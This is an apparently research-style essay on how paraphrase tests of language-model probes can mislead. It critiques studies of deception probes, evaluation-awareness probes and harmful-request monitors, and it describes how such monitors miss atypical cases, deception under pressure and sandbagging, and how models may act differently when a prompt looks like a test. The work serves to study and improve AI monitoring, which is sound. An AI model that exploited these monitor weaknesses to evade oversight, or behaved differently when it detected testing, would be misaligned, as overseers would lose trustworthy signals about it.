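The datasets differ, but most of this gap probably comes from the standards. A word swap can change what a review says about a film and leave the review just as positive. A rewrite test needs a standard closer to that of Dyrmishi and colleagues, because all that matters is whether the concept under test survived. But a yes-or-no label is too coarse. An email whose anger drops from 6 to 4.5 is still angry, so it would pass a label check even though the drop would lower A's projection by 3.

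In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) generated altered examples for five language tasks and had people check those that passed automatic filters before adding them to the AdvGLUE benchmark. The filters removed 60 to 80 percent of the examples, for changing too many words or for not fooling enough models. Five people then labeled each remaining example. Of these examples, the researchers dropped 30 to 40 percent because the annotators disagreed and 20 to 30 percent because the label had changed. They discarded about 90 percent of the examples overall. The abstract attributes this to changed or misleading meaning, which overstates the case because the filters had already removed most of the examples for other reasons. Wang and colleagues note that unreliable labels lead researchers to "underestimate the model robustness", which is the same error as a false surface-bound verdict.

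The problem persisted after the bad examples were removed. ELECTRA, one of the models Wang and colleagues tested, scored 93 on the ordinary tasks and 42 on the filtered benchmark. They had selected examples that fooled several models, so the lower score exaggerates how often such a model would fail in practice. But people agreed on the right answers and ELECTRA got many of them wrong, so some of the failures were real.

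The rates from this research don't carry over to rewrite tests. An attack keeps searching until the classifier's output changes, and if the classifier is good, changing the meaning may be the easiest way to do that. A rewriter usually has no access to the projections, so it can't select rewrites that lower them. But a researcher who picks out the rewrites with the largest falls in projection as examples of surface dependence does select for this, and those rewrites are also the most likely to have lost the concept.

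### Benchmarks that language models paraphrase

Later studies replaced word swaps with paraphrases written by language models. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 of 34 models did worse on the paraphrases, which the paper attributes to limited robustness. As part of its evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning, the paper reports that the models' average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase, but these averages would also match if all five paraphrases had drifted by the same amount.

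Navarro Carranza (2025, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*) found that accuracy on school science questions fell by 6 to 10 points after the questions were paraphrased, and also blames the tested models for the drop. Automatic checks confirmed that each paraphrase was long enough and differed from the original, but did not compare the meanings of the two. Navarro Carranza acknowledges that a manual inspection found paraphrases with added or missing information. Nobody knows how much of the drop these paraphrases explain.

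Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, criticise earlier work for this problem, which they call "meaning drift". They used one model to judge whether each paraphrase asked the same question and another to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People agreed with the results on 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs. Average accuracy mostly changed by 5 points or less, but for up to 23 percent of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across the paraphrases. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain all the instability.

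Bad paraphrases may explain much of the apparent failure in the best models. When Faghih and colleagues required a second judge, GPT-5, to approve the paraphrases of maths word problems, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. For the very small Qwen-3 0.6B it stayed high, at 17.7 percent before and 18.8 percent after. The paper takes this as confirmation that its findings hold, which seems right for the weaker models. But when a model rarely makes real mistakes, bad paraphrases can account for a large share of its apparent ones. Direction A is the extreme case, since all of its apparent failure comes from the rewrites.

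### When the wording is part of the concept

Some weakening may be unavoidable. If swearing and capital letters are part of what makes an email angry, no rewriter can make the email formal and keep all the anger, so it seems unfair to call the loss an error. Morris and colleagues describe a clear case, the task of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct answer. Offensive language is a more practical example, because a slur can be most of what makes a sentence offensive.

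Whether the objection works for anger depends on what the researcher means by "anger". If the concept is how angry the customer is, it stays at 6, because the customer is just as angry after someone else has tidied up the prose. A's fall from 12 to 9 then shows a real dependence on wording, and the surface-bound verdict is correct. If the concept is how much anger the email expresses to a reader, it fell from 6 to 4.5. A fell by the same proportion, so the surface-bound verdict is wrong, even though the emails and projections are the same.

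So the researcher has to define the concept before running the test. Dyrmishi and colleagues count a change as valid only if people perceive the same "semantic properties of interest" in both texts. Someone who chooses a definition afterwards can defend a favoured direction by attributing any fall to drift, or reject it by attributing the same fall to surface dependence. In practice, much of the definition depends on the question readers are asked. They could easily give the same formal complaint different ratings when asked "How angry is this customer?" and "How angry does this email sound?"

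If a concept's definition includes a surface feature, the test can't use that feature. No rewrite can remove the slurs from a text and preserve a concept that partly consists of slurs, though a researcher could still test whether the direction depends on length or layout. Anger is a harder case, because readers may disagree about whether swearing is part of anger or only a sign of it. Some will rate an email as less angry because its swear words are gone, even when the instructions tell them to ignore register, and their ratings would then make a direction that responds to swearing appear to track anger.

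## How does a shift toward typical examples make a direction look invariant?

A rewriter can also make the opposite mistake and turn a text into a stronger or more typical example of the concept. This shift can hide a direction's dependence on surface features, which a faithful rewrite would have exposed, so the researcher wrongly accepts the direction as invariant.

### Strength and typicality

Two customers email their internet provider to complain. One writes, "I am furious. This is the third outage this month." The other writes, "Congratulations on your third outage this month. Do let me know if I can pay extra for a fourth." Readers might rate both emails 8 for anger, but most would probably pick the blunt one as the better example of an angry email. The emails would then have the same concept strength but differ in typicality.

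In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people find some members of a category more typical than others. For example, a goldfish is a more typical fish than an eel. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that typical members aren't necessarily the most common. They have most of the properties that members of the category tend to share, and few that belong to other categories. Chickens are common, but people don't find them very typical birds. Similarly, even if most of the complaints a company gets are sarcastic, readers could still find the blunt ones more typical of anger.

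People can judge typicality separately from other questions about a category. In 1978, McCloskey and Glucksberg collected typicality ratings for 449 items and also asked people how certain they were that each item belonged to its category. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined these ratings with Rosch's and compared them with the internal representations of more than 40 language models. The models grouped words into categories much as people do, but their representations matched human typicality ratings poorly, with correlations below 0.2 for most models. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) had also found only modest sensitivity to typicality in earlier models.

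These studies used nouns such as "robin" and "chair", so they don't establish whether an anger direction gives higher readings to typical angry emails, but they do show that we can't assume it does. The wording that readers find most typical may not be the wording that changes a direction's reading most, and a shift toward typical examples misleads a rewrite test only if it adds something that affects the reading.

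There is reason to expect some overlap, though. Checkervarty (2026) notes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that the training data for monitoring probes are almost always synthetic. If one language model writes the angry examples that define a direction and another rewrites the test emails, both may tend to show anger in the same standard ways. Nobody appears to have measured this overlap.

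### Added anger can make up for a lost surface cue

Suppose the rewriter makes the company's angry emails formal and also raises their average anger from 6 to 7.5. Direction B loses 3 units from the lost informality and gains 3 from the added anger (2 × 1.5). Direction A responds only to anger, so it gains 3.

| Direction | Original emails | Formal rewrites | Change | Verdict if the researcher assumes no drift |
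|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | +3 | surface-bound (wrong) |
| B | 15 | 15 | 0 | invariance (wrong) |

The researcher would keep B and reject A, which is the wrong way round.

The AUC gives a different but equally misleading result. If the calm emails also become formal and stay at 3 for anger, the AUC rises from 0.92 to 0.98 on both directions, and accuracy at the old thresholds rises from 84 to 91 percent. A researcher looking only for a drop would conclude that both directions had passed easily.

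In the additive model, a change of register alone leaves the AUC unchanged, so a rise suggests that something else has changed, and the anger itself is an obvious candidate. Alternatively, the direction might respond more strongly to anger in formal text, or the rewrites might be more uniform than the originals and so have less noise. None of these explanations shows that the direction is robust.

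The two effects on B don't have to cancel exactly. Suppose the change in projection has a standard deviation of 3 across the researcher's 50 test emails. An average change smaller than about 0.8 would not be statistically significant. Any rise in anger between about 1.1 and 1.9 points would therefore hide B's dependence on register.

Weakening can have the same effect when the surface change pushes the reading up. If a rewriter makes formal complaints informal, B should rise by 3, but a loss of 1.5 points of anger would cancel the rise. Drift can cancel the effect of a surface change only if the two push the reading in opposite directions.

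We don't know how often this happens, but a rewriter might be more likely to add anger if the prompt tells it to keep the anger, because stating an emotion outright is an easy way to preserve it. This is a guess, and researchers would have to check it for their own rewriter.

### Directions that respond to stock phrases

A shift can mislead the test even if the amount of anger stays the same. Suppose direction C's reading is 12 if an email contains an outright statement of anger, such as "I am furious", in any register, and 0 if it doesn't. All the emails below have 6 points of anger.

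| Emails | Direction A | Direction C |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt originals | 12 | 12 |
| Formal rewrites of the blunt emails | 12 | 12 |
| Sarcastic originals | 12 | 0 |
| Formal rewrites that keep the sarcasm | 12 | 0 |
| Formal rewrites that replace the sarcasm with "I am furious" | 12 | 12 |

If the researcher tests only blunt emails, C passes. The invariance verdict is correct, because C doesn't depend on register. But it would be a mistake to conclude that C tracks anger, because the rewriter changed a surface feature that doesn't affect C and added the one that does.

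A rewriter that produced more varied emails might have exposed the problem. A customer who wrote "I'm so mad right now" could express the same anger formally by cancelling the contract and threatening legal action. C's reading would then drop to 0, whereas it stays at 12 if the rewriter puts "I am furious" in every formal email.

If half of the test emails are sarcastic and the rewriter adds the phrase to all of them, C's average rises from 6 to 12. Ratings of anger wouldn't explain this rise, because anger stays at 6 and only typicality changes.

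Direction C is an extreme case, but some real probes also respond to text about a concept when the concept itself is absent. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe for deception by Llama-3.3-70B. The probe gave far lower readings on ordinary responses unrelated to deception, as a perfect deception probe would, but it also sometimes gave high readings when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. Apollo Research suggests that the probe may partly detect "deception-related" text.

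Later work tried to identify the cues. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B had a chance to lie. The probe's AUC was 0.87 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, but only 0.71 on the model's reports about its trades and 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on data from these three settings scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the relevant information.

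Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into their main patterns of variation and had GPT-5-mini describe the texts at either end of each pattern. Several of the patterns that the role-play probe relied on most contrasted denying something with admitting it, and GPT-5-mini's descriptions of them mention an explicit "No" and common phrases of denial. This fits the idea of a stock cue, but it is weaker evidence than the drop in AUC. The researchers had instructed GPT-5-mini to watch for surface cues and mark them down, which may have encouraged it to find them. They also didn't remove these patterns from the running model to test their effect.

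The clearest experiment tested probes for malicious requests. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". This reverses the rewrite test by removing the concept and keeping most of the wording. The probes had correctly labelled at least 98 percent of the harmful requests, but they correctly labelled only 8 to 37 percent of the harmless versions and called the rest malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to break up the pattern of the original requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

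So these probes needed little more than the typical wording of a malicious request. This may be partly because their training data paired harmful requests with general instructions and questions. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the same kind of data, so the probes had little need to learn anything else. Training on harmless requests with alarming wording might have produced better probes.

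### How far real probes depend on typical wording

Other probes depend much less on stock wording. *Whether, Not Which* is the closest parallel to the sarcastic emails. It trained probes to tell eight emotions apart in texts that contained emotion words, then tested them on vignettes that contained almost none.

| Models | Trained on texts with emotion words, tested on vignettes | Trained and tested on vignettes |
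|---|---|---|
| Two with 1 billion parameters | 0.81 and 0.85 | 0.93 and 0.95 |
| Four with 8 or 9 billion parameters | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Learning a direction from texts with emotion words lowers its AUC by the difference between the columns, about 0.10 to 0.12 for the small models and 0.05 to 0.07 for the larger ones. Even this may overstate the effect of the words themselves, because the two sets of texts differ in other ways too. The texts with emotion words were crowdsourced, while a clinical psychologist wrote the vignettes. A direction that responded only to emotion words would have scored close to 0.5 on the vignettes.

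The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 have some protection against this problem. Sofroniew and colleagues told the model never to use an emotion's name or its direct synonyms in the stories that define its vector. The vectors also responded to messages that only implied an emotion, such as one about a colleague who took credit for the user's work. But a story can contain stock cues without naming the emotion. In the five angry stories printed in the paper as examples, two characters have trembling hands and two tear up paper. The message about the colleague ends with "I want to scream". The experiments don't test whether a vector might respond to these familiar signs of anger but miss a dry, sarcastic remark.

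There is also evidence from other concepts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes were right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for classifiers that saw only the text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents two transcripts from a large Qwen model that end with the answer "Yes.", which is true in one and a lie in the other. The lie scored higher than any of the 197 honest transcripts from that model. The final word can't explain this difference, but this is a single pair chosen as an illustration.

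The results suggest that probes vary a lot in how much they rely on stock cues. A researcher therefore can't assume that a direction is or isn't like C.

### Losing the borderline emails

Rewriting can also make the test easier. Direction D moves by 2 units per point of anger in informal emails but by only 1 in formal ones, so it depends on register. As before, the standard deviation within each group is 3.

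| Emails | Anger in angry emails | Anger in calm emails | Gap on direction D | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal originals | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Faithful formal rewrites | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.76 |
| Exaggerated formal rewrites | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.92 |

Because the direction has become half as sensitive, the AUC drops when the rewrites are faithful, which exposes the problem. If the rewriter also makes the angry emails angrier and the calm ones calmer, doubling the difference in anger between the groups, the larger difference offsets the lost sensitivity and the AUC doesn't change.

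This could happen if the rewriter removes borderline cases. Some angry emails are only slightly angrier than some calm ones. A rewriter might turn a line such as "I suppose I'll have to call again" into a plain complaint or a polite request. If the result usually matches the email's label, the groups move apart, but if it often doesn't, they mix and the AUC falls. Telling the rewriter to "keep the anger" for one group and "keep the calm tone" for the other gives it the label, so the groups are more likely to move apart.

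Comparing average projections would reveal the shift in this case, because the angry emails' average projection on D falls from 12 to 7.5. The averages would hide it only if formality also happened to add about 4.5 units to every email's projection. The shift is therefore mainly a danger to researchers who report only the AUC.

The AUC could also stay at 0.92 without the groups moving apart, if each group's average anger stayed the same but its spread on direction D halved. That requires the variance to fall by 75 percent. One study of lost variety found falls of about that size, but in the cohesion of student essays, so it doesn't show that a rewriter would reduce the variance of anger readings as much.

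No study of rewriting has measured how many borderline items disappear, but deception research has a rough parallel. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o label each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, then removed the 766 of 1,995 responses (38 percent) labeled ambiguous. Removing responses that have no clear label is reasonable, and they report it openly. But their AUCs apply only to the clearer cases, and a monitor in use also has to score the ambiguous ones. A rewriter that turns ambiguous texts into clear ones narrows the test in much the same way, but the number of texts stays the same and the researcher may not notice.

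There is more direct evidence that model-written text can make probes look better than they are. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others, first with conversations written by language models and then with samples from existing datasets.

| What the probe detects | AUC on generated conversations | AUC on samples from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
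| Replies that could harm a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The probe for instruction-following seems to transfer fairly well from one kind of conversation to another in the generated data, but it does little better than guessing in the other data. The generated conversations may be more typical examples, but they may also resemble one another in style or leave out difficult topics. Checkervarty didn't measure typicality, and the two sets contain different conversations rather than originals and their rewrites. The source of the text therefore matters a lot, but typicality is only one possible reason.

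### What a monitor can miss

Researchers have found that some probes respond to typical wording, and that probes can generalise better across generated conversations than across those from existing datasets. The rest of the argument is an inference that a rewriter told to change only the wording adds the cues a direction responds to, often enough to change the verdict. Researchers could test this by comparing readers' grades of strength and typicality with the projections.

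If the inference is right, a monitor that uses the direction will work less well in practice than in testing. Suppose the company uses direction C to forward angry emails to senior staff, and a fifth of its angry customers are sarcastic and never state their anger outright. C would catch every angry email in the rewritten test set, where the rewriter had added "I am furious" throughout, but would miss one in five in practice. If sarcastic emails are as angry as blunt ones, the missed emails would include some from the angriest customers.

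Deception probes can perform very differently on typical and less typical cases. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B with a standard pair of prompts, one telling the model to act as an honest person and the other as a deceptive one. The probe's AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the instructions tell the model to lie. The researchers suggest that such lies follow stereotyped patterns. On a set of questions from the MASK benchmark, where the model knows the facts but is under pressure to lie, the same probe's AUC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing and means that honest answers usually scored higher than lies.

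Training the probe on prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised its AUC on the MASK questions to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked the best prompts after seeing the results, so this figure is somewhat optimistic, but it suggests that the weakness lay partly in the choice of direction. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A team that had tested the standard probe only on the lying game, or on paraphrases of it, would have seen no sign of the problem.

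The probes for malicious requests failed in a similar way. When Wang, Wei and colleagues tested them on harmful requests from two datasets not used in training, the probes detected between 0 and 43 percent. The researchers report accuracy rather than AUC, so a poorly placed threshold may explain some of these failures, but anyone using such a probe as a monitor could easily have the same problem.

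A test set can also be unrepresentative in ways unrelated to wording. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that activation probes struggle with long texts and conversations of several turns. Even faithful rewrites of short emails wouldn't test a probe on either.

Denied anger is even harder to detect. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate vectors for emotions that the situation implies but the speaker doesn't express. The one for anger responds to people saying "I am not angry" or "it's okay" when they have reason to be upset, and it has little in common with the ordinary anger vector. When users criticised the model and it replied calmly, this vector was active and the ordinary one wasn't. The researchers think it represents deflecting the emotion, not a hidden feeling, so whether a monitor should count such cases depends on its purpose.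 If it should count them, a rewriter that changes "It's fine, honestly" to "I am furious" removes the kind of email the ordinary vector is likely to miss.

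## How far do published rewrite tests rule out drift?

Most of the rewrite tests below don't rule out drift. Some report no check on the rewrites, and the most thorough check passed rewrites that had changed the task. A verdict may still be true without a check, but other explanations remain possible. Those explanations are inferences from how researchers set up their tests, not findings of the papers.

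### When a request starts to look like a test

Devbunova separated a prompt's purpose (testing a model or getting help from one) from its layout (benchmark question or ordinary chat), two properties that usually go together. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and chat requests. Devbunova then trained another probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

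| Prompts | Purpose | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | test | 0% | 100% |
| Requests from chat users | help | 0% | 0% |
| Requests rewritten as benchmark questions | help | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Devbunova concludes that the standard probe detects layout instead of purpose, because it flagged the rewritten requests and missed the dialogues.

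A rewritten request may no longer be a request for help. For example, a user might ask, "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" The benchmark version might be a question about which process makes bread go stale faster in a refrigerator, followed by four possible answers. People who want help rarely supply answer options, so most readers would probably take the new version for an exam question. Devbunova defines purpose as the intent behind the prompt, and the user's intent hasn't changed, but the model receives only the prompt. If "test" means what a reader would take the prompt to be, DeepSeek-V3 added the concept to texts meant to lack it, as with the calm emails that came back angrier. Most of the standard probe's 94.5 percent could then be correct answers.

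As precautions, Devbunova instructed DeepSeek-V3 to preserve the intent of each request and not to present it explicitly as an evaluation, and rewrote only requests that suited one of three benchmarks. The only check on the finished rewrites was a search for leaked answers, which was useful because those answers had hidden part of the effect of layout. Leaked answers are easy to find because they often sit in a field marked "Answer:", but a change of purpose has no such marker. To detect one, someone has to read the rewrites and judge what they are for.

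Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on how the rewrites read. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, they had language models classify Devbunova's prompts as tests or not. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B scored above 0.9 on real benchmark questions but near zero on the rewritten requests, so they took almost all of the rewrites for tests. Nayan and colleagues conclude that these models classify by format, but the result is equally consistent with the rewrites having become test questions.

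The dialogues have the opposite problem. They come from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations, but Devbunova kept only the opening turn of each. A line such as "Did you catch the early train?" may come from a test, but nothing in it shows that. Even a direction that tracked evaluation perfectly would have nothing to detect, so the standard probe's 0 percent could be correct too. Devbunova describes these prompts as an approximation.

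If a prompt counts as a test because of where it came from, the standard probe was wrong about both the rewritten requests and the dialogues, but it may have been right about both if a prompt counts as a test because it looks like one. Devbunova's evidence that the probe responds to layout is strong under either definition. It is still unclear whether layout is a surface feature here or part of what makes a prompt a test.

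The probe trained on all four groups looks much better under the definition by origin, but it may have learned shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all of the requests in benchmark layout and none of the real benchmark questions, so the probe could tell the two apart by DeepSeek-V3's style. It could also separate lines of dialogue from requests to a chatbot without recognising a test. Devbunova tested this probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups, where any such shortcut would still work. If DeepSeek-V3 had also reworded the real benchmark questions, its style would no longer have revealed the label.

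Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models' safety. Neither probe labelled any of them as a test. Every label is wrong if the prompts are classed by their source, so the 7.2 percent error rate does not extend to other kinds of test.

Devbunova's claim that tone has no effect also needs a caveat. The standard probe labelled 0 percent of the chat requests as tests before DeepSeek-V3 made them formal, so the figure could not fall. It could rise only if formality pushed prompts over the probe's threshold. A smaller change would not show up, because Devbunova reports labels and not projections. The figure could fall in benchmark layout, where the probe labelled 88 to 91 percent of the formal versions as tests and 94 to 95 percent of the conversational ones. Tone, or something else that changed with it, may therefore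 have a small effect.

### A collapse that wording may not explain

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) found a much larger drop and concluded that the direction was surface-bound. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, linear probes separated the "honest" and "dishonest" activations with an AUC of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari then applied the direction to paraphrases of 106 held-out questions.

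| Paraphrase | AUC across the models |
|---|---|
| Replacing words | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| Restructuring the sentence | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| Translating into another language and back | 0.52 to 0.58 |

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased, but does not name a paraphrasing tool or report checking that the paraphrases kept their meaning.

Drift could have contributed to the drop in AUC, because questions about misconceptions often depend on a single word. Changing "Can coughing stop a heart attack?" to "Can coughing help during a heart attack?" might change which answers are correct. But drift would have to be extreme to explain the whole drop. If both groups are normally distributed, a fall in AUC from 0.9997 to 0.59 means that the gap between them shrank by more than nine-tenths. Replacing a few words is unlikely to have changed the meaning of most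 questions that much.

Dependence on wording doesn't explain the drop well either. Zolfaghari had earlier tested the probes on MMLU, whose questions share far less wording with the training questions than a paraphrase would. The AUC was at least 0.99 for four of the five models. A direction tied to the phrasing of the training questions should have done worse on MMLU than on the paraphrases.

The losses were also almost the same for every kind of paraphrase. Within each model, the three AUCs differ by less than 0.02, well within the sampling error for 106 questions. If the paraphrases had caused the losses, through either drift or new wording, light edits would probably have done less damage than heavy ones. The uniform collapse suggests a cause that all three conditions shared.

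One candidate is the fine-tuning. Zolfaghari trained each version by adding a small set of new weights, called an adapter. Zolfaghari acknowledges that the adapters in the paraphrase experiment may have had different settings, because the original computing environment was lost. This could matter a lot, because in a separate control, Zolfaghari trained pairs of adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell them apart with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1. If the direction came from one pair of adapters and the test activations from another, the direction might fail on any wording.

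The text itself is another possible explanation. The paper doesn't specify whether the paraphrased questions still came with their answers. Even before fine-tuning, probes separated correct from incorrect answers with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84, so leaving out the answers would remove some useful signal.

Zolfaghari could test both possibilities by repeating the paraphrase experiment with the original wording of the same 106 questions. An AUC near 1 would mean the paraphrases lowered the score, while an AUC near 0.55 would mean something else did. The paper compares the paraphrase results only with those of the main experiment. The surface-bound verdict could therefore still be false, though probably not mainly because of drift.

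### Choosing rewrites by their scores

Some researchers use a probe to choose the rewrites. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models behave differently when a prompt looks less like a test. They started with 371 of Apollo Research's role-play prompts, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each prompt seven times in the style of an ordinary user. The researchers kept the rewrite that scored highest on a probe for resemblance to ordinary use, or the original if no rewrite scored higher.

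The share of prompts above the probe's threshold rose from 14.8 to 26.4 percent. Across six models, deceptive answers became about 25 percentage points less common on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more honest when a prompt feels like real use. The rewrite is supposed to change how much a prompt resembles a test while preserving its task, so drift here means a change in the task.

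Their check was more thorough than most. Claude noted what it had changed, and the researchers then audited all 371 rewrites by hand to confirm that each kept the original intent. But in the paper's example, the rewrite changed the task. In the original, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks why it was missed. Claude answered in character and blamed technical problems, which counted as deceptive. In the rewrite, a user has missed the deadline and asks what to tell the manager. Claude advised the user to admit fault, which counted as honest.

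Both versions give the same facts, but one asks the model to play a character who lies and the other asks it for advice. A model could invent the excuse in the first and recommend honesty in the second regardless of whether it treated either prompt as a test. The change follows from the rewriter's instructions, which asked it to turn any question into one from the narrator, such as "what should I say when ...?", so it probably occurs in much of the set. An audit that checked for the same facts and the same goal would pass every such rewrite.

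In another printed pair, the rewrite weakens the request to lie. The original character wants to spread false rumours about a colleague, Emily, whereas the rewritten user wants to "subtly reinforce negative perceptions" of her. The model is no longer told that the rumours are false, so it could help without lying. A third pair, about an athlete who took a banned substance, keeps the lie intact, so the amount of drift varies between prompts.

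The labels add to the problem. A language model labeled each answer by comparing it with sample honest and deceptive answers for the original scenario. Its instructions defined a refusal as a reply that discusses honesty, deflects or declines instead of attempting an answer. Claude's advice about the deadline discusses honesty at length but also suggests what to tell the manager, so the right label is debatable. Human raters agreed closely with the labels on 500 responses, but that doesn't show that the two tasks are equivalent.

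The models may still have responded to the resemblance to a test. The smallest model, GPT-OSS 20B, gave only 2.7 percentage points fewer deceptive answers, while the other five gave 23 to 39 points fewer. Xiong and colleagues suggest that awareness of evaluation grows with model size. Larger models might also be more inclined to give principled advice when asked. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

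Choosing the best of seven rewrites creates another problem, which would affect any rewrite test that did the same. Suppose that rewriting an email changes its projection on direction A by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3. The highest of seven rewrites would average about 4 units above the original, even though rewriting has no average effect.

Selecting rewrites by score can also turn random errors into consistent drift. Direction A responds only to anger, so its highest-scoring rewrites will tend to be those in which the rewriter added anger. Even if the rewriter is as likely to remove anger as to add it, the selected emails will be angrier than the originals. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, a user asking for advice is more like ordinary use than a scripted role-play is, so selecting by probe score may have favoured the rewrites that changed the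 task most.

Xiong and colleagues also found that prompts with larger gains in probe score more often led models to switch from deception to honesty or refusal. They take this as evidence that the probe captures something that matters for behaviour. But the same correlation would appear if changing the task both raised the score and removed the reason to lie.

The researchers included a control in which they randomly altered sentences, and only 15.1 percent of those prompts scored above the threshold. They conclude that targeted rewriting caused the rise to 26.4 percent. The control does show that random disruption isn't enough to produce that rise. But the researchers didn't ask for a more natural style in the control or choose the best of seven versions, so it can't show how much of the rise came from selection. Comparing the chosen rewrites with ones picked at random from each set of seven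 would isolate that effect. In the paper's data, the average gain grew as Claude wrote more candidates, up to about seven, as expected if selection contributed.

### Fixed phrases barely change the text

Fixed templates avoid most of these problems because they don't rely on a rewriter. *The Confidence Manifold* tested a probe for correct answers using five versions of each answer to 817 questions: the original and four with an added opening such as "Simply put". Drift is therefore a minor concern in that test.

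The probes in *The Confidence Manifold* handled rewording slightly better than the paper suggests. The paper reports that AUC fell from 0.998 on the training answers to 0.926 on the reworded answers, and attributes the drop partly to the paraphrases. But the reworded answers also belonged to new questions. On new questions in their original wording, probes in the same model, Qwen2-7B, scored 0.94, so the added phrases account for a loss of only about 0.01. The phrases also moved the activations very little. The variance among versions of the same answer was about a seventeenth of the variance between correct and incorrect answers.

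The test was easy to pass. Every added phrase comes before the answer, and the researchers read the activation at the last token, which is the same in all five versions. One of the five versions is not reworded at all. Correct and incorrect answers also get the same phrases. In the additive model, a phrase that raises every projection by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC would barely change even if the direction responded to the phrase.

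The evidence supports an invariance verdict for these four phrases, but the paper goes further and concludes that the probe detects correctness and not style. It also says that the control rules out the plausibility of the answer's wording as an explanation, although the templates don't change that wording. In the same paper, a Qwen2-7B probe trained on these questions had an average AUC of 0.66 on three other question sets, compared with 0.90 on the original set. This drop doesn't prove that the probe relied on style, because the datasets differ in more than style, but it does show that passing the template test is weak evidence for a general correctness direction.

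Nayan and colleagues reached a similar verdict of invariance, but their additions were less harmless. They trained a probe on some of a set of 400 questions labelled as resembling either testing or deployment, then tested it on altered versions of held-out questions. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B and how often the model itself gave the right label.

| Version of the questions | Model's own accuracy | Probe AUC |
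|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.575 | 0.996 |
| With instructions to reason in a set format | 0.510 | 0.983 |
| With a statement that the AI is undergoing testing | 0.427 | 0.991 |
| With that statement and a warning about retraining | 0.338 | 0.991 |

Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewrites disrupted the model's answers but left its internal representation intact. Their figures suggest that the model was instead responding to the statement that it was being tested. After that statement, its accuracy rose by 27.5 percentage points on the test questions and fell by 57 points on the deployment questions, meaning it more often answered that it was being tested. That seems a reasonable response to the new information, and it counts as an error on the deployment questions only because the researchers kept the old labels.

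If the statement turned every question into a test, a direction that tracks testing should give higher readings on the deployment questions than it did without the statement. The AUC can't show whether that happened, because the same text went into both groups and may have raised all the readings together. The average projections could show it, but without them the probe's high AUC is consistent with either a direction that tracks testing or one that tracks the subject matter of the original questions. A false invariance verdict is therefore possible, and drift would be one of the causes.

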